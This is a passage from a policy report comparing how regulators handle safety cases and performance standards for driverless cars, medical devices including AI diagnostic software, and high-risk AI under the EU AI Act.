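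The regulation will apply automatically to every party to the 1958 Agreement that doesn't object or give notice that it won't apply it from that date, so the full list of parties it covers won't be known until the six months are over. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported the package, but that doesn't commit them to approving vehicles under it. Khastgir expects Britain to be among the first to put the rules into practice.

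The drafters are already preparing amendments. A new working group holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its proposals by January 2029. Its list of possible topics includes handovers, remote assistance, priority vehicles and end-to-end AI. The group must decide by consensus, and its proposals must be performance-based and technology-neutral. They can therefore include numerical limits, but probably not many that apply to only one kind of system.

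## California's driverless-car permits: a safety case judged by a licensing agency

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also licenses human drivers, now reviews a safety case before a driverless car goes on the road. No US federal agency does this. On 28 April 2026, the department adopted rules that require every maker to describe its safety case in its permit application. The rules also allow driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, which California had banned, on the state's roads, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

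### From the Vehicle Code to the permit

Outside supervised testing, section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code bars autonomous vehicles from public roads until the DMV approves the maker's application. The DMV must approve it if the maker has followed the rules and done the testing "necessary to satisfy the department" that the vehicles are safe, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024). The section itself requires a few design features, such as a light in the cabin showing that the system is driving. It contains little about how the car should drive, beyond requiring the car to be able to stop if the system fails and nobody takes over.

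The legislature also told the DMV to adopt any performance standards it considers necessary, so the DMV could have written a school-bus test with a pass mark. The federal requirement for "objective terms" does not bind it, because a state permit is not a federal safety standard. A future federal standard could, however, displace some of California's requirements. The DMV chose the safety case instead of a test. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, and that the DMV wants makers to explain which standards and methods they used.

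Under the 2018 rules, the maker certified that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The 2026 rules keep that certificate but also require the maker to give the reasoning behind it.

California takes more of a risk with its definitions than the SELF DRIVE Act would. The Vehicle Code defines an autonomous vehicle by the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016 "as may be revised", so a new edition could apparently change which cars need a permit.

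### Three permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars needs three California DMV permits in turn. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* set the mileage requirements.

| Permit | Who is in the vehicle | Road miles needed first: cars | Road miles needed first: heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, ready to take over | None, but the maker must have tested under controlled conditions | The same |
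| Driverless testing | No driver needed; no paying passengers | 50,000 with a test driver | 500,000 with a test driver |
| Driverless deployment | Members of the public or freight | 50,000 under the driverless testing permit | 500,000 with a test driver and 500,000 without |

Truck makers may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 test miles outside California. A car company with a driverless permit needs another 25,000 test miles before it can add areas or types of road. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge fares.

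These distances are too short to show that a car is safe. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would support only the claim that the car has no more than about one such crash per 17,000 miles. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year at that rate would have an injury crash about every 17 months. The rules also don't require the miles to be free of crashes. The maker reports its crashes, system failures and hard braking, and the DMV decides what they mean.

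The rules define hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Hard braking only triggers a report, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so braking hard for a child on a 25 mph residential street need not be reported.

### What the DMV gets to read

The safety case must be a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The maker must describe its evidence in five areas:

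- functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera
- artificial intelligence safety
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The safety case must also cover 14 elements, including the operational design domain, maintenance, remote assistance and misuse by passengers, or explain why any omitted element does not apply.

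None of the 14 elements specifies how the car must drive. The most exacting element, on remote assistance, requires the maker to state the average and maximum delay on the link between the car and its human helpers. The description of testing "may include" how the tests cover known and unknown unsafe scenarios. The list does not mention acceptance criteria, which the SELF DRIVE Act would require. In California a maker could leave out how often it lets its cars illegally pass stopped school buses, unless the DMV asked.

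The DMV also reads only a description of the safety case. After comments on its first draft, it clarified that manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the argument, because the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer who sees only a description can find gaps in the argument but can't tell whether the test results are reliable.

The DMV's second concession was to drop a draft requirement that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It did so after companies objected that "material" was unclear and that filing every change would be a burden. The DMV now receives a new description when a company makes a further application or when the DMV requests one.

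A company with a driverless testing permit needs a fresh application for changes such as new areas, different hours, another vehicle model or a top speed more than 15 mph higher, but not for a new version of the driving software. It could therefore replace most of the code that drives the car without having to defend the new version first. The California DMV does record the software version on its application forms so that it can track risks by version, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

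### What happens to a weak case

The DMV has ten business days to tell a company applying for a testing permit whether its file is complete. It then reviews the contents, with no deadline, and may consult outside experts, who must keep the company's information confidential. If the DMV finds a deficiency, it must give the company a reasonable time to correct it, and must deny the application if the company doesn't. It can also refuse a permit because it considers the cars an unreasonable risk. The company can then demand a hearing.

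NHTSA would have no such power under the SELF DRIVE Act. But California's rules set no standard for how good an argument has to be. The company will nearly always know its system better than the DMV does, so a refusal may depend on whether the DMV hires experts who can find the flaw. The rules let the DMV decide whether to hire them.

After issuing a testing permit, the DMV can cut the size of the fleet, limit the area, hours or weather in which it operates, or require a person in the car. It can suspend the permit on 15 days' notice, or immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

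### Thirty seconds and two minutes

California set some duties in statute rather than leaving them to the safety case. AB 1777, which became law on 27 September 2024 according to California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), sets duties towards emergency crews for companies whose vehicles run with no human operator inside. The matching DMV rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

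- A remote operator must answer the company's emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
- A police officer or firefighter near the car must be able to reach a remote operator through the car's own voice link within 30 seconds.
- The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the crew move it.
- When officials send an "emergency geofencing message", which marks an area that cars must leave or avoid, the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

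The time limits apply to the company's response, not the car's. The Act requires the company only to send the instruction within two minutes, although FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* reported that it must get the vehicle out of the area by then. The company would not breach that duty if the car stayed stuck behind a fire hose for another ten minutes.

The case for putting these duties in statute came largely from incidents in San Francisco involving cars that companies had already certified as able to obey the rules of the road. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024) describes 911 calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic for minutes or hours, and cars that drove away from police officers who had stopped them. In June 2023 a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped in the road and blocked emergency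 vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. That August another Cruise car collided with a fire engine that had its emergency lights on.

A uniform rule is also practical, because a fire crew may meet cars from several companies in one night and can't learn a different procedure for each. A safety case lets every company design its own solution, which is useful for braking software but a nuisance for crews calling an emergency telephone line. A 30-second limit is also easy to check, since anyone with access to the line can time a call.

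Giving way to an emergency vehicle is harder to check. The April 2024 version of the bill would have required a body chosen by the DMV to check how each model responded to emergency lights and sirens. The committee's analysis called it an unnecessary burden to single out one traffic rule for outside certification, and the legislature left the check out of the final Act. The maker now certifies that its system is "designed to" detect and respond to emergency vehicles as the Vehicle Code requires. Section 21806 of the Code is fairly specific: a driver must pull to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay stopped until the emergency vehicle has passed. But a certificate about the design is not evidence of how often the car actually pulls over.

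AB 1777 also dealt with a gap in traffic enforcement. San Francisco's police had been unsure whether they could cite a car with no driver, or whom to cite. An officer who sees a violation can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it. Under the April 2024 version of the bill, the manufacturer would have received an ordinary citation and had 60 days after a conviction to fix the fault. The notices now serve mainly to give the DMV data on the violations that police officers happen to see.

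### UL 4600: what the argument has to cover

California's phrase "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. UL 4600, the main standard for judging safety cases in automated driving, uses the same phrase. UL published the first edition in 2020, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The DMV does not require makers to use UL 4600, but they could cite it among the "relevant standards and best practices" that the rules call for.

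UL 4600 lists many topics, graded from mandatory to recommended, and a maker can leave out some of the less binding ones if it gives a reason. For emergency vehicles, the maker would have to show that it had identified the types its cars might meet, dealt with the ways the system could miss them and gathered evidence that the system's response works. The standard does not set a stopping distance, a pass mark for road tests or an acceptable level of risk.

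Its lists are therefore most useful for finding problems a team has overlooked. Working through them may, for example, lead a team to consider for the first time what the car should do when it can hear a siren but not locate it. The lists are less useful when a company has already considered a problem and settled for a poor answer.

### When the argument becomes paperwork

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, makes the best-known criticism of safety cases. It argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. With Waymo's school-bus fault, an engineer asked to prove that the car stopped for buses could have collected hundreds of recordings of it stopping, while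 one trying to show that it was unsafe around them would have been more likely to keep watching after the car stopped and see it set off too early.

The worst documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, should have exposed the danger. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and it had wrongly rated the critical fire hazard as tolerable. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the work as a matter of filling in documents.

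Safety cases should be assessed independently, as their defenders usually argue and UL 4600 requires, but the assessor also has to read the case and be able to reject it. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which the Review found had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check its work. The DMV at least has the power to reject a safety case.

Another remedy is to include counter-arguments in the safety case. If the case claims that the car stays stopped for a school bus, the maker would also list reasons it might not, such as a passing lorry hiding the bus's lights, and answer each with evidence. This adds some of Leveson's method to the document, though the same engineers may still pick objections they know how to answer. California's list of elements does not require counter-arguments.

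UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements with a threshold tied to a particular claim. Suppose a maker claims that its cars illegally pass no more than one stopped school bus in 10,000, and the fleet then passes three in its first 5,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more would be under 2%, so the maker would have to correct the car or withdraw the claim. This is probably the best protection against a safety case that is written and never revisited, but it works only for events that happen often enough to count. California collects data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars, but its rules do not tie those figures to claims in the safety case.

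Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because the video it first saw had ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed that account. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report about the crash to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

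Under the permit system, the DMV acted quickly once it had the facts, taking the driverless fleet off the road 22 days after the crash. It did not have to show that the car had failed any particular test.

The DMV had handled earlier warnings much worse. According to the committee's analysis, it never received reports of the incidents behind San Francisco's 911 calls. Cars with a deployment permit had no duty to report collisions or disengagements (moments when the automated system stops driving), and companies did not count disengagements when no human was in the car. After the collision with the fire engine, the DMV took no formal action, and Cruise voluntarily halved its San Francisco fleet. The DMV could only take away the permit altogether. The power to impose partial restrictions fills that gap. Companies testing driverless cars must also report each month any car stranded in a traffic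 lane, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

It is less clear that a safety case would have prevented the dragging. The car was leaving the traffic lane to stop somewhere safer, as regulators normally want after a failure. According to a 2024 investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned, the system had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so pulled over instead of staying where it was. The 2026 rules include a "post crash vehicle response" element, which requires the maker to describe how it will communicate about a crash, support the people involved and collect data. A company could describe all of that without considering whether someone might be under the car.

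The DMV also still depends on companies for much of its evidence. The Vehicle Code requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The DMV can ask for later footage too, but the Code does not require the recorder to keep any, and the dragging happened after the impact.

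## US medical device law: mandatory performance standards that were hardly ever written

California leaves most of the required driving behaviour to the company's own argument. Congress tried nearly the opposite for medical devices in 1976. It wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to write mandatory performance standards for medium-risk devices, a group that turned out to include more than a thousand types. The FDA issued its first standard, for the connectors on electrode wires, 21 years later.

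### Three classes of device

President Ford signed the *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* on 28 May 1976, after several devices had harmed patients. The most publicised was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. By 1975 doctors and others had reported at least 16 deaths connected with it, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by a US advisory body. The new law sorted devices by risk:

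- Class I, such as tongue depressors: "general controls" are enough. These include registration, honest labelling and good manufacturing practice.
- Class II, such as hearing aids and catheters: general controls are not enough, but people know enough about the device to write a performance standard for it.
- Class III, such as pacemakers and heart valves: the FDA must approve the device before sale, on evidence that it is safe and effective.

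Section 510(k) of the amended act also required the maker of a new device to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling it. For a Class II device, Congress seems to have expected the notice to show that the device met the standard. With no standard to check against, the FDA asked only whether the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In most cases nobody had reviewed the safety of the older device either.

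Class II also grew far larger than its designers intended. By April 1983, expert panels and the FDA had placed or proposed to place 1,093 of about 1,700 device types in it, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress (GAO 1983). Experts told the auditors that people offered three choices tend to pick the middle one. Some panels had also asked whether a device could injure someone, when they should have asked how likely that was.

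### Forty staff-years each

The FDA knew how much work standards took because it already wrote them for products that emit radiation. On average, a radiation standard had taken more than three years and 40 staff-years to draft, and enforcing it took another 24 staff-years every year. At that rate, drafting 1,093 standards would have taken almost 44,000 staff-years. The FDA's device and radiation bureaus had 779 staff-years available in 1983, so drafting alone would have taken them 56 years. Enforcement would then have needed more than 26,000 people. The FDA itself estimated that the whole task would take 120 years.

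The procedure made matters worse. The 1976 law required five separate public notices for each standard, and the first let makers ask for the device to be put in a different class instead. A maker could also insist on an advisory committee. In 1981 President Reagan added a cost-benefit test and White House review for major regulations. The FDA then decided that, before starting on any standard, it would consider several alternatives, such as asking makers to fix the problem voluntarily.

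Writing a standard could take years, as it did for defibrillators. A laboratory in Utah produced a first draft in December 1973, and four more followed. The FDA passed the final draft to a private engineering association in 1978, and in April 1982 it became a voluntary standard. Some experts GAO interviewed thought a mandatory standard might be obsolete before the FDA could publish it.

As a short cut, the FDA proposed in 1980 to endorse voluntary standards that industry bodies had already written. Opponents objected that no statute allowed this and that endorsement would turn private documents into regulations without public comment. The FDA's general counsel agreed with the objection about public comment, and the agency dropped the proposal in 1981.

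In 1983 a House subcommittee accused the FDA of "bureaucratic neglect" but acknowledged the "practical impossibility" of writing a standard for every Class II device. The statute was unclear. Its definition of Class II implied that each device needed a standard, while another section said that the FDA "may" write one. At a hearing in 1984, the FDA's chief counsel argued that the agency had to write the standards, while the device industry's trade association argued that it could choose whether to do so. Congress settled the question in 1990.

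The harm caused by the lack of standards is hard to estimate. Several experts told the auditors that Class II devices had done well enough under general controls, with no apparent ill effects. But manufacturers did not have to report deaths and injuries until December 1984, so few people could have noticed ill effects. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1986 audit that found the FDA learned of less than 1% of device-related injuries in hospitals.

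The FDA also checked devices only lightly before sale. It spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) notice, compared with 1,200 on a Class III approval. Between 1976 and 1982 it received 19,431 notices and found only 333 of the devices, or 1.7%, not equivalent to an older one. GAO told Congress in *Medical Devices* (November 1989) that the FDA had still not developed the performance standards.

### Special controls instead

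Congress removed the duty in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990*. Class II became the class for devices that need "special controls", and a performance standard is only one of these. The FDA can also use guidelines, patient registries, studies of devices already on the market or any other suitable measure. It has to write a standard only if it decides one is necessary, a rule that remains in *21 U.S.C. § 360d*. The 1990 law also replaced the five notices with the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

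This was a sensible change, since nobody was likely to write a thousand standards. But the Institute of Medicine points out that it left a gap. By definition, general controls are not enough to make a Class II device reasonably safe, yet the FDA may decide to add no special control. It is then unclear what, under the law, makes the device safe enough.

### The first mandatory standard

Even with the simpler procedure, the FDA took until May 1997 to issue a performance standard. The FDA's *Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires and Patient Cables* (1997) covers the wires that connect a patient to a monitor. Some ended in bare metal pins that could be plugged into a power cord or a wall socket. Between 1985 and 1994, 24 infants and children received severe shocks from such wires, and five died.

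The FDA had tried nearly everything else before turning to a mandatory standard. It issued an alert in 1985 and stopped clearing home breathing monitors with exposed pins. In 1993 a 12-day-old baby died in hospital on a monitor that its maker had sold with safe wires, but the hospital was using a cable from a second company and electrodes from a third. The danger came from replacement parts, which the FDA could not address by reviewing new monitors one at a time. A mandatory standard could prevent such deaths because it would apply to every company that sold a wire or cable.

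The rule requires wires that cannot touch a hazardous voltage. The FDA took this requirement and its test from one clause of an international standard for medical electrical equipment. Wires for the ten riskiest types of device had to comply within a year, and the rest within three.

The objections resembled those regulators hear about software. Medtronic, a large device maker, wanted companies to certify that they met a recognised voluntary standard, according to Medtech Insight's *Electrode lead wire reg based on international standards sought by device manufacturers*. One commenter suggested firing any employee who connected a patient to mains power. Some hospitals said their staff were too professional to make that mistake, but the FDA replied that nurses had been responsible for three of the electrocutions.

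The hazard was very easy to define. An inspector can check whether a pin reaches a live contact, and the result does not depend on the surrounding conditions. Even so, a binding rule came 12 years after the first reported death. The FDA has adopted very few mandatory device standards, and NHTSA is planning tests for behaviours that are much harder to specify.

### Recognised standards, and what the FDA still reviews

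Later in 1997, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act gave the FDA a legal basis for using voluntary standards. The agency can recognise all or part of a standard from a national or international body, and a maker can then submit a "declaration of conformity" to meet some of the submission requirements, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Updates List of Recognized Consensus Standards*. The standard remains voluntary, so a maker can supply other evidence instead. EU device law gives harmonised standards a comparable role.

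Recognition is much quicker than rulemaking. FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026) took effect on 19 February 2026, the day it was published, and the agency accepts comments on the list at any time. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List* (2026) reports that the update added 31 standards and modified more than 75 entries. The FDA can also leave out any part of a committee's standard that it disagrees with. In May 2026 it recognised a new edition of ISO 10993-1, which covers whether a device's materials harm the body, but excluded a clause on estimating biological risk, according to the consultancy Freyr Solutions' *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard* (2026).

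A new Class II device now usually reaches the market in four steps:

1. The maker finds the regulation for its type of device. If the type is new and the risk is not too high, the maker can ask the FDA to create a Class II category for it, through a process called De Novo.
2. The maker works through the special controls for that type.
3. It assembles its evidence. For matters such as electrical safety it may declare conformity to a recognised standard.
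4. The FDA reviews the submission. For a 510(k), it asks whether the device has the same intended use as an older one and, if the technology differs, whether the data show that it is as safe and effective. Since 1990 the maker has had to wait for a written order before selling.

Many recognised standards describe how to test a material or a component, so a declaration of conformity can save the FDA from rechecking a test method but can't show that the whole device does its job. The comparison with an older device is also limited, because a new product can be equivalent to a mediocre one and the 1990 law does not require the maker to compare it with the best device on the market.

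### An AI system that reads retinas

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage that can cause blindness) without needing a specialist to look at the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes and upload the images, and the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

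IDx-DR was a new type of device, so the FDA created a category for it, "retinal diagnostic software device" (*De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, Innolitics' copy of the decision). The special controls are in *Diagnostic Devices*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

| Subject | What the special controls require |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clinical tests of "sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, and negative predictive value", with confidence intervals |
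| Conditions | Tests "under anticipated conditions of use", and data on how results vary with the user and the camera |
| Software | A full technical description, a hazard analysis, a process for cybersecurity, and measures to deal with failed components |
| Users | A training programme, and a test of its effect on how well users perform |
| Changes | A protocol describing how large a technical change could "significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" |
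| Labelling | The accuracy results, a description of the patients tested, and a warning that the result is only a screening diagnosis |

These requirements are far more specific than "respond appropriately", but they set no pass mark. The regulation specifies which numbers the maker must report, and the FDA judges whether those numbers are good enough.

In a trial of more than 900 adults, the IDx-DR software detected 87.3% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5% of people without it (its specificity). It beat the targets set before the trial, according to the University of Iowa (2018).

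The regulation also requires predictive values because, at the same accuracy, the share of referrals that are correct depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes and 200 have the disease the software detects. At the trial's accuracy, the software finds 175 of them, misses 25 and wrongly refers 84 people without it, so about two-thirds of its referrals are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 have the disease, it finds 44, misses six and wrongly refers about 100, so fewer than a third of its referrals are correct.

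Confidence intervals matter for a similar reason. If 200 people in a trial had the disease, a measured sensitivity of 87.3% would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 83% to 92%. A company that reported only the 87.3% would make its evidence look stronger than it was.

Individual products do have acceptance thresholds. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022) lists those for AEYE-DS, a rival system under the same regulation, as a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. The system scored 93% and 91% in a study of 531 people. The FDA could accept different thresholds for the next product without changing the regulation. This flexibility is useful if one system screens in a hospital and another in a remote village, but consistency then depends on the reviewers.

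This method suits retinal screening better than driving because the software makes one decision per patient, and specialists can establish the right answer independently. Testing it on several hundred patients gives a usable estimate of its error rate. A robotaxi makes many connected decisions, and experts may disagree about the right one. A driving regulator could still prescribe the measurement without setting a pass mark. For example, it could require every maker to report the share of school bus encounters in which its cars stayed stopped, with a confidence interval and a description of the roads. That would fill a gap in both the SELF DRIVE Act and California's permit rules.

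### When the software changes

In June 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR, whose main change was a new component that judges whether a photograph is good enough to use. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), a copy of the clearance documents, shows that the FDA still examined the maker's hazard analysis, design documents, cybersecurity controls, list of unresolved faults, and test protocols with pass/fail criteria. The submission was dated September 2021, almost nine months before clearance.

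For clinical evidence, the maker ran the old and new versions on data from 850 participants in the original trial. Sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%, while the share of patients who received a usable result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%. This is good evidence that the new version reads the old images about as well, but weaker evidence of how it will perform in the clinic. The new component also changes when staff are told to retake a photograph, and a study of stored images can't fully show how staff will respond.

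A nine-month review is a poor fit for software that its maker could improve every few weeks. Section 515C, which Congress added to the device law in December 2022, lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can later make any change that fits the plan without a new submission. For IDx-DR, such a plan might have allowed a new image-quality component if accuracy stayed above a stated level on a stated set of images.

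Congress had to create this exception itself because the law already required a new submission for a significant change, and an agency can't waive a legal duty through guidance. The statute doesn't specify which changes are acceptable; makers propose them in a plan, which the FDA reviews. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on plans for AI devices recommends that makers describe each intended change, how they will test it and what risks it might bring. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI devices more broadly, from design to monitoring after sale.

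The same act added section 524B, on cybersecurity. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, supply security updates, and give the FDA an inventory of the software components, including open-source ones. The special controls for IDx-DR already required a cybersecurity process, but special controls cover one type of device at a time, and guidance is not binding. A statute could impose the duty on all connected devices at once.

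Section 524B lists processes that companies must follow, much like the cybersecurity plan in the SELF DRIVE Act. It is therefore likely to remain useful as attacks change, because companies will still need to fix serious weaknesses promptly. A statute that named an encryption method could soon require one that is no longer secure.

### Infusion pumps and the safety case

An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports involving pumps, and makers carried out 87 recalls (FDA, *Infusion Pumps*). The reports included more than 500 deaths, and software defects were among the most common problems (Occupational Health & Safety, *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks*, 2010). A report does not prove that the pump caused the injury, but the pattern led Jeffrey Shuren, who ran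 the FDA's device centre, to speak of "rampant problems". He described the FDA's response as its first action across a whole class of devices (FDAnews, *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action*, 2010).

The FDA found similar faults in several types of infusion pump from different makers, and traced many of them to design and engineering. In its white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the agency admitted that dealing with failures case by case "has not been adequate". The finding also weakened the usual 510(k) comparison, because proof that a new pump is as good as an old one is not very reassuring if existing pumps share design faults.

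In April 2010 the FDA issued draft guidance that asked makers of infusion pumps for a "safety assurance case", though it could have proposed a mandatory performance standard instead. It finalized the guidance in 2014 as *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. The maker has to connect the pump's design to the measures that make it safe, and support the connection with evidence. *Tired of Problems with Infusion Pumps*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, called the approach "somewhat unusual" for a device submission.

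Suppose a worn key on an infusion pump registers twice, so a nurse who types 5 gets 55. The patient would receive the drug at 11 times the intended rate. The maker might claim that a faulty key can't start an infusion at the wrong rate. It could argue that the software ignores a second press within a fraction of a second, the nurse must confirm the rate on the screen, and the pump can't run above a set limit for each drug. The evidence would include tests on worn keypads and trials with nurses. An FDA reviewer could then ask whether a tired nurse reads the confirmation screen or just presses "yes".

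The guidance formally makes "nonbinding recommendations", but a company that ignores them still needs the FDA's clearance, so the request has practical force that UL 4600 lacks in most of the United States. The FDA reads the argument before the pump goes on sale and can refuse clearance, whereas under the SELF DRIVE Act a vehicle maker would keep its safety case on file until NHTSA asked for it.

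There is little good evidence on whether the safety cases made pumps safer. The original figures are counts of reports, not failures per million infusions, so they are a poor baseline. In the same guidance, the FDA also asked for other kinds of engineering information, and hospitals kept using pumps cleared earlier. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Infusion Pump Class I Recall Root Cause Analysis 2026* (2026), an industry blog, treats serious pump recalls as a continuing problem. But a recall can mean that a pump was badly designed or that its maker has become better at finding faults. A fair test would compare the failure rates of pumps cleared with and without a safety case in similar hospitals.

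## The European Union: general requirements in law, details in harmonised standards

Voluntary standards carry more legal weight in the European Union than in the FDA's system. Since 1985, much EU product law has stated only "essential requirements", broad duties such as protecting users' health, and has left the technical detail to standards bodies. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks a standards body for a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

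A maker may prove compliance without following the standard, but Johansen notes in *When the technical meets the political* that this is often costly. The European Ombudsman observes in a letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following the standard can in practice be the only way to prove compliance.

### From "sterile" to a dose of radiation

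The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts its essential requirements in Annex I. Under one of them, makers must use "appropriate, validated methods" to sterilise any device they label as sterile. This requirement covers both syringes and hip implants, and it sets no sterilisation dose or acceptable failure rate.

The harmonised standard EN ISO 11137-1 sets out a procedure for makers that sterilise devices with radiation. The maker measures how many microbes a device carries before treatment, establishes the dose needed to kill them and checks that this dose reaches every part of a packed load. A companion standard, EN 556-1, requires that the chance of a living microbe remaining on a device be no more than one in a million.

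By the rule of thumb used earlier for school buses, a maker would have to test three million syringes and find them all sterile to show this by testing alone. It can avoid that because each equal increase in radiation dose kills the same proportion of the surviving microbes. Suppose a syringe starts with 1,000 microbes and every 2 kilograys kills 90% of those left. Nine doses of that size, 18 kilograys in total, bring the expected number of survivors down to one per million syringes. Driving software has no comparable curve from which a developer could calculate its failure rate at a million junctions after testing it at a few hundred.

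An outside assessor called a notified body still examines the maker's sterilisation process before the device goes on sale. It can check the process against the standard instead of having to decide what "appropriate" means. The Commission can update the list of cited standards without amending the Regulation. It did so in January 2026 for several subjects, including sterilisation and clinical investigations, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026), listed by DIN Media.

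### Human oversight and accuracy in the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies the same method to "high-risk" AI. This category includes certain uses in recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. The Act's duties for high-risk AI mostly do not apply to automated cars, because separate vehicle-approval law covers them.

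Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, and Article 15 requires the system to be accurate and robust. Both leave most of the required behaviour unspecified.

| Duty | What the Act specifies | What a standard would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate | How often overseers must catch a wrong output, and how much time they need |
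| Remote biometric identification (Article 14) | Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities | What makes a person competent, and what a separate check involves |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The level must be "appropriate", and the provider must state it in the instructions | Which metric to use, on what data, and the minimum score |
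| Robustness (Article 15) | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Which faults to test, and how much performance the system may lose |

The two-person check is the most specific of these requirements, and it is a rule about staff. An inspector can find out whether two people confirmed a match without knowing how the software works.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter has to confirm each rejection. The screen has an override button and a warning against trusting the ranking too much, so the company can plausibly claim to satisfy Article 14's human oversight requirement. But if the recruiter has ten seconds per applicant, the button will do little good. A standard could require a trial in which the company adds 100 wrongly rejected applicants to the recruiters' normal workload and counts how many of those rejections they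 overturn. The committee writing the standard would have to set the pass mark.

The choice of accuracy metric can matter even more. Suppose the same software assesses 900 men and 100 women, and is correct for 97% of the men and 77% of the women. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and the company can truthfully print that figure in the instructions. The software would meet a standard that required 90% accuracy overall, but not one that required 90% for each group. Article 15 does not specify which measurement to use, though EU discrimination law and the Act's rules on training data are also relevant to such a case.

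### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, for the AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The two committees had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Files lists ten subjects in the request, including human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

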